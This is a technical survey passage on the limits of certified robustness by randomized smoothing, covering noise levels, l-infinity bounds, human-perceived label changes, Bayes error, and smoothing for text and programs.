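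Whether training with noise helps depends on the interference distance, the distance between separate regions of the same class. In one version of the theorem, class 1 consists of balls that are farther apart than the noise can reach, and class 0 fills the rest. Training with noise then shrinks each ball, and smoothing shrinks it further. Training without noise is better at every smoothing level the theorem covers.

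If the regions are close together, noise in training can join them up. Here is an example on a line, with noise spread evenly over an interval instead of a bell curve:

1. Class 1 occupies the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 1.2 to 2.2. Class 0 has the gap between them and everything outside. All the inputs lie between 0 and 2.2.
2. Smoothing uses an interval of width 4.2. Class 1 has a total length of 2, so it never gets more than 48% of the votes. The smoothed classifier returns 0 everywhere and is wrong on 91% of the inputs.
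3. Training with noise of width 0.5 fills the gap, because at least 60% of the noisy inputs that arrive at any point in it come from class 1. The base classifier now returns 1 from 0 to 2.2.
4. After smoothing, class 1 wins everywhere between 0 and 2.2, with up to 52% of the votes. Only the inputs in the gap are wrong, which is 9%.

If the gap were 0.3 wide, the same training noise would not fill it, and the error rate would stay high. Even when the noise does fill the gap, the improvement harms the thin class. Training with noise makes the classifier assign a narrow strip of class 0 to class 1, so that class 1 covers enough area to win the vote.

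Pal and Sulam checked these predictions on two-dimensional data with randomly placed discs. Adding noise in training never helped when the discs were far apart, but it did help when they were closer, once the smoothing was heavy enough.

They also trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at many noise levels between 0 and 1 and smoothed each network at several levels. Training with some noise always reduced the error rate. Researchers usually set the training noise level equal to the smoothing level, but this was not always the best choice.

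Pal and Sulam suggest that real image classes consist of regions packed closely together. The experiments are consistent with this but are weak evidence for it, because training with noise also helps a network recognise noisy copies of images, however far apart the regions are. The theory leaves out this benefit because it assumes a base classifier that already gives the best answer at every point. The experiments also measured errors on clean images, not certified accuracy.

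### Varying the noise level

A thin class calls for lighter noise than a wide one, so it is natural to choose the noise level σ separately for each input. In the slab of width 2, reducing σ from 1.0 to 0.25 would double the certified radius at the centre, from 0.48 to 0.96.

Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) proved that, in high dimensions, a certificate based on the vote share alone requires the noise level σ to change very gradually between inputs. If a slight change to a CIFAR-10 image lowers σ from 0.5 to 0.45, the noisy copies, which used to land about 27.7 from the image, give or take 0.35, now land about 24.9 away. Practically none of the original copies were at that distance, so a base classifier could return a different label there without losing a vote at the original image, and the vote share alone cannot provide a certificate.

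The table gives the limits for an image whose top label has 99.9% of the votes. If the noise level at a nearby input is below the listed fraction of the image's noise level, smoothing cannot certify that the two share a label, however close they are.

| Dataset | Lowest permissible ratio of noise levels |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 0.994 |

The actual restriction is stricter, because the ratio has to be closer to 1 at larger distances. Súkeník and colleagues also found that several earlier methods picked the best noise level for each test image without accounting for this problem, so their published certificates had no valid proof.

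Their own method sets the noise level from an input's average distance to its 20 nearest training images. An input in a sparse region gets more noise, on the assumption that it is probably far from the decision boundary. The level changes by at most 1% or 2% per unit of l2 distance. The closest images in two CIFAR-10 classes are typically about 5.5 apart, so at the 1% rate their noise levels differ by less than 6%. The method can therefore give a thin class only slightly different noise from a wide class next to it.

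Súkeník and colleagues' method gave better certified accuracy than constant noise at noise levels of 0.12 and 0.25, but was generally worse at higher levels. It did not significantly change the imbalance in accuracy between classes. On CIFAR-10 at a noise level of 0.5, the standard deviation of the class accuracies was 12.0 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for constant noise. The method worked better on a two-dimensional example in which one class is a narrow sector of a circle. They suggest it works less well for photographs because pixel distances do not match differences in content.

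Sun and colleagues' method avoids the restriction by keeping the noise level constant within the certified region. Outside that region, the level may jump to any value. Other researchers had kept the level constant by storing a region around each test image, but this can make the answer for one image depend on which images came before it. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues achieved relative improvements of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% over the best earlier method with varying noise, at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0.

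Still, choosing the noise level is itself a classification problem, with its own regions. Sun and colleagues smooth this choice with noise at least as heavy as the heaviest level available, because otherwise its certificate would limit the final radius. The system therefore has to identify which images need light noise using heavily noised copies. If those images form a thin layer between others, the vote over noise levels can assign them the wrong level, just as an ordinary vote can misclassify a thin class. The method works best if easy and difficult images are far apart.

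### Small changes to every pixel

Smoothing with Gaussian noise is suited to the l2 distance, and its guarantees are much weaker for the l-infinity distance. Changing all d coordinates by the same amount moves an input √d times that amount in l2 distance. On CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, an l2 radius of 1 therefore guarantees an l-infinity radius of only 1/√3,072, or about 0.018, which is less than 5 of the 255 grey levels. By comparison, half the smallest l-infinity distance between CIFAR-10 training images with different labels is 0.106, or 27 levels.

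Smoothing would need an l2 radius of 5.9 to guarantee 0.106 in this way. That is impossible for many images, because the closest images in an average pair of classes are 5.475 apart in l2 distance, and the radii of two images with different labels cannot add up to more than the distance between them. Even the usual attack size of 8/255 requires an l2 radius of 1.74, but the two closest test and training images with different labels cannot both have a radius above 1.42. A robust classifier may exist for these attacks, but an l2 certificate cannot prove it for every image, because an l2 ball large enough to contain all the permitted changes also contains many that are not permitted.

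Replacing the Gaussian noise with some other kind does not help much. Consider a base classifier that compares the average of all the coordinates with a cutoff, and returns A below it and B above it. Suppose the noise is independent in each coordinate, with standard deviation σ. Whatever the shape of its distribution, the average of thousands of such values follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ/√d. If A has a vote share of pA, then raising every coordinate by

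ε = σ × Φ⁻¹(pA)/√d

moves the average far enough to cost A its majority. No certificate that relies only on the vote share can exceed this, because the base classifier might be the one just described. For a vote share of 99.9% and an l-infinity radius of 0.106 on CIFAR-10, σ would have to be about 1.9, nearly twice the difference between black and white.

Several groups published impossibility results on smoothing in 2020. According to Gao and colleagues, Blum and colleagues proved that in high-dimensional images, the noise required for distances such as l-infinity dominates any useful information. Mohapatra and colleagues cite a paper by Kumar and colleagues on the curse of dimensionality in smoothing. They also cite *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, which derives certificates for other distances as well as limits on them.

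The effect of dimension depends on what the extra pixels contain. To certify against an attack of 8/255 with a vote share of 99.9%, σ must be about 0.56 for a CIFAR-10 image and 3.9 for an ImageNet photograph. But if the larger picture is only an enlarged version of the small one, the noise it tolerates grows by the same factor as the noise required, so the l-infinity radius stays the same. The higher resolution then makes certification no harder, but it also brings the certificate no closer to the 27 grey levels that the gaps between classes would allow.

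The worst case in this argument is unlikely for photographs. A cat in slightly brighter light is still a cat, and a reasonable network would not use average brightness to tell cats from dogs. A larger l-infinity radius is therefore possible in principle, but establishing it would require proving that the network does not rely on brightness in this way, which cannot be determined from the vote share.

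## Small changes that truly alter the class

A certificate guarantees only that the classifier's answer stays the same within the certified radius, and the picture's true class can still change there. If someone can turn a 3 into a 5 within that radius, the classifier gives both pictures the same label and must be wrong about at least one of them, so the certified radius is too large.

Certified accuracy does not count this error, because it compares the classifier's answer only with the original picture's label. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, note that evaluators apply this label to every neighbouring point because they sometimes do not know the true labels there.

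### Digits that people read differently

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small edits that make people read one MNIST digit as another. Their automatic procedure did not consult the classifiers they later tested:

1. Take a test digit and the training digits with other labels. Rotate, shift, shear and resize the training digits slightly, and find the closest match.
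2. To change as few pixels as possible, find those where the two digits differ by more than half the range. Group them into patches, and change only the patches needed for a convincing new digit.
3. To stay within an l-infinity limit instead, move every pixel towards the matching digit by at most 0.3 or 0.4.

One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An edit counted as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a new label.

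| Edit | Share of digits that people read as a new digit |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| About 25 pixels, by any amount | 55% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

They then tested another group's network, which has a proven accuracy of at least 87% on MNIST test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatic edits of that size, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits edited by hand, it matched 12% of the time. The proof is still correct, because it guarantees that the network's label stays the same even when an edit changes the label people give.

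Networks without a certificate showed the same pattern. Among the edits of up to 0.3 that changed people's answers, an undefended network agreed with people on 33%, and a network adversarially trained against edits of that size agreed on none. The percentages match a set of only 21 images, so the difference is seven images. But Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks against attacks of different sizes, and those trained against larger attacks agreed with people less often.

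### Why test accuracy does not reveal the problem

A classifier can keep the same prediction when a change to the input alters the true class, and still score well if the dataset contains no such altered inputs. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial example. The first coordinate of each input is 0.5 for one class and −0.5 for the other, and it alone determines the true class. The second coordinate is 1 or −1, and in the collected data it nearly always has the same sign as the first. A classifier that uses only the second coordinate is accurate on these data, and its prediction stays the same under any change smaller than 1. But a change of just over 0.5 to the first coordinate can alter the true class, and the classifier will not detect it.

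In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a similar feature. It predicts the digit 8 fairly well and remains predictive under changes of 0.4 per pixel, but an 8 drawn with a thin pen has fewer bright pixels and is still an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits made the networks rely less on such features and brought their answers closer to people's. Networks trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended one.

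Later results on resisting both kinds of error are more encouraging. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) found that a network trained on both kinds of altered image at once was relatively robust to both. It also found that the earlier automatic procedure mislabels its edited digits, and used labels from people instead. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a search for large changes that do not change a network's correct answer, but notes that nobody has yet applied the usual methods for measuring human perception to such images.

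### Edits compared with the gaps between images

The distance between MNIST images with different labels overstates how much an image can change before its true label changes. The closest test and training images with different labels are 0.812 apart in l-infinity distance, which suggests that a classifier could safely keep its answer constant up to 0.4 from each image. But people read a different digit in 88% of the images hand-edited by that distance.

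An edit can change an image's true class without matching an existing image of the other class. If each pixel can change by up to 0.4, the edit can draw a new stroke that stands out from the black background by 0.4. It can also fade an old white stroke to 0.6 and brighten its surroundings to 0.4, leaving a contrast of only 0.2. The result looks unlike anything in MNIST, but people can still read it.

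The same may be true of CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Sharif and others in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about its photographs. These changes are slightly smaller than 27/255, which is half the smallest gap between differently labelled training images.

These edits are less of a problem for smoothing when distance is measured in l2. One edit turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, each by between half and all of the pixel range, which is an l2 distance of 2.2 to 4.5. At σ = 0.5, smoothing with 100,000 noisy copies cannot certify a radius above 1.91, so no such certificate could include the edited image.

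Replacing even a small object in a photograph also usually takes a larger change than current methods can certify. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an l2 distance of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry at 22. Random noise of the same size is imperceptible. To certify a radius of 19 with 100,000 noisy copies, σ would need to be about 5, or five times the difference between black and white. Within a radius of 3.0, an attacker who changes every colour value in a patch by 0.5 can alter a patch only about 3.5 pixels wide.

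### What people see in altered photographs

People can label a photograph differently after a change much smaller than the distances between ordinary photographs. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained networks to design changes to ImageNet photographs. They showed each altered photograph for a fifth of a second to people recruited online, who chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or insect.

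At an l2 distance of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. When the network changed an image toward a particular category, people chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The 60% is better evidence that people saw a new class, because they could not answer "none of these" and some of the 90% may therefore reflect confusion. Viewing times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference.

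The effect depended on the direction of the change. Random changes of size up to 30 left people's answers intact, and changes designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect. People's labels for photographs, like a network's, are therefore stable under random noise but change nearby in a few rare directions. However, 30 is ten times the largest certified radius in the ImageNet results above, and Gaziv and colleagues found that even with their most efficient network, changes had to reach a size of about 9 before people chose the intended category more than 10% of the time.

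On CIFAR-10, attacks of the usual size appear to change the correct labels of some images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that classified 73.71% of test images correctly under attacks of up to 8/255. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, about 7% of the whole test set, were invalid.

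Most of the people and the network assigned the same wrong class to 39% of the invalid images (about 280, or 3% of the test set). The other invalid images showed nothing clear. If people labelled all the remaining test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the level at which Bartoldson and colleagues predict that larger networks and more data will stop helping.

These figures could be too high, because the three people also made mistakes on the clean versions, so some invalid images were probably unclear before the attack. They could also be too low, because the attack targeted a network, and one that targeted people might change more labels. Three raters from one team are too few for a precise estimate.

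*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes similar cases at 8/255. Like the attacked network, observers overwhelmingly saw an altered house as a road. They also consistently saw an altered sea as a mountain. Earlier evidence was weaker. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), altered images made most people less accurate, but only when they had little time to look.

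Most certified radii on CIFAR-10 are below 1.74, the l2 distance that an l∞ attack of size 8/255 can reach. The few images with larger radii are probably among the clearest examples of their class.

### A limit from ambiguous labels

Some pictures are ambiguous before anyone alters them. Zhang and Sun show a photograph that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. No classifier can be right every time about such pictures, and the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve is called the Bayes error. Zhang and Sun argue that the Bayes error also limits certified accuracy, and they put the limit for CIFAR-10 at 67.49% under changes of up to 2/255. The best certified training method they cite, from 2023, reached 62.84%.

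They calculate the limit in three steps:

1. Estimate how densely each class fills each part of input space, by placing a small cloud of probability around every image and adding up the clouds.
2. Spread each class's probability evenly over all the permitted changes. Classes that overlapped or nearly touched now overlap more, which raises the Bayes error.
3. Count every input near the resulting boundary as an error, and add the Bayes error of the rest.

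The first step is the weakest because CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class, far too few to determine a density in 3,072 dimensions. The result therefore depends heavily on the width of the clouds. Spreading the training images themselves by the permitted change of 2 grey levels would produce no overlap, because the closest images with different labels are 54 levels apart.

The third step also counts the attack twice. Suppose two equally common inputs with different labels lie 2.5 apart on a line, and an attacker can move either of them by up to 1. A classifier that splits the line halfway between them is always right. But the published formula gives an unavoidable error of 25%, because it spreads the inputs over every position the attacker can move them to and then requires the classifier to withstand a second move.

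Existing results suggest that the limit is too low. Changing each pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 2/255 keeps the image within an l2 radius of about 0.43. Linear interpolation between the certified accuracies of diffusion denoising at radii of 0.25 and 0.5 gives about 69% at that radius. Bartoldson and colleagues' network also kept 73.71% accuracy under attacks of up to 8/255, although this doesn't prove that other attacks of that size would fail.

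Some images are ambiguous, however. Zhang and Sun point out that when several people relabelled CIFAR-10 images, they disagreed on more than a third of them. But a single differing label counts as disagreement, and an image that nearly everyone calls a cat reduces a classifier's accuracy very little.

Zhang and Sun also tried a stricter test, which required the classifier to be correct, not just constant, at every neighbouring input they sampled. Certified accuracy fell from 60.12% to 54.26% on CIFAR-10. On an artificial dataset of two overlapping crescents, it fell from 84.24% to almost zero, because inputs with different labels occur close together and no constant answer can be right for all of them. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) instead relaxes the requirement by letting a small share of the permitted changes alter the answer. The limit then rises with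 that share. According to the paper, people may also question whether Bayes error is relevant to datasets such as MNIST, which give each image one definite label.

### Text and the choice of distance

Xiong and colleagues found that most studies of how data affect robustness run experiments only on images, and warn that the findings may not hold for other kinds of data. Text is a hard case because one word can decide the class. Zhang and Sun give the example of a spam filter that stops recognising a spam email when someone deletes one unimportant word, such as "just". The email is still spam, so the filter is wrong. Deleting "not" from "this film is not good" is also a one-word edit, but it reverses the review's meaning, so a classifier should change its answer.

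Gaussian noise cannot be added to words directly, so smoothing for text needs another kind of noise and another distance. One option is to delete words at random and measure distance by the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced. Suppose each word disappears with probability p, and an attacker makes k edits. With probability at least p^k, all the edited words disappear, and the original and altered texts leave identical remainders. No label's vote share can therefore change by more than 1 − p^k. A label with vote share pA keeps its majority if

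p^k > 1.5 − pA.

The table shows how many edits this covers when the top label has 99% of the votes. It also shows how often the evidence remains when the class depends on a single word and when any one of 30 words would reveal it.

| Chance of deleting each word | Edits covered | Single deciding word survives | At least one of 30 words survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | almost 100% |
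| 90% | 6 | 10% | 96% |
| 99% | 66 | 1% | 26% |

A long review that praises a film in 30 places can keep its label under heavy deletion because the evidence is spread widely, as it is in a picture of a cat that stays recognisable under pixel noise. A short review whose label depends on "not" cannot keep it as reliably. When each word is deleted with probability p = 0.9, the vote shares for the versions with and without "not" differ by at most 10 percentage points. If both versions are classified correctly, at least one of them wins with no more than 55% of the vote, which is below the more than 60% required to certify a label against even one edit.

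Deliberate edits can change the label of a long text too. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, who asked people to change the meaning of documents with as few edits as possible. Random edits would seldom change the right words, so the label of a long text may be stable under random deletion even when a few well-chosen edits would reverse it.

Another option is to permit only synonym substitutions. The noise then replaces each word with a random one from its list of synonyms, so swapping a word in the input for a synonym changes the vote little if the two words have similar lists. The certificate no longer covers inserting or deleting "not", since neither is a permitted change.

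Nearby inputs tend to share a label under this distance only if the lists preserve meaning. Lists that group words by similar contexts may put "good" next to "bad". Even swapping synonyms can change the label, since "an inexpensive production" may be praise and "a cheap production" a complaint.

A perfect distance would always place inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier, so no simple rule can produce it. With such a distance, the nearest-neighbour rule would need only one labelled example per class. A handmade synonym list solves a small part of this problem.

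### One instruction in a program

Numerical closeness means even less in executable programs. On ordinary PC processors, the byte 116 can encode an instruction to jump if two values are equal, and the byte 117 an instruction to jump if they are not. Changing one byte by 1 can therefore reverse a decision, such as whether to delete a file.

Deletion smoothing still works mathematically on a program's bytes, because the classifier reads the noisy copies without running them. But programs a few edits apart can behave very differently, and whether they share a label depends on what the label means. Many edits leave a malicious program malicious, but a single edit can also disable the harmful part. Xiong and colleagues note that attackers can alter malicious programs to get past a detector without losing the harmful behaviour.

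Because one small edit can change whether a program is malicious, a certificate is more useful when a malware detector labels a program malicious than when it labels it harmless. The region certified as malicious may include a version that one edit has made harmless, but a false alarm about a broken virus does little harm. If the detector certifies a program as harmless, the region may include a version in which one reversed jump skips a password check, and the detector is then guaranteed to miss it.
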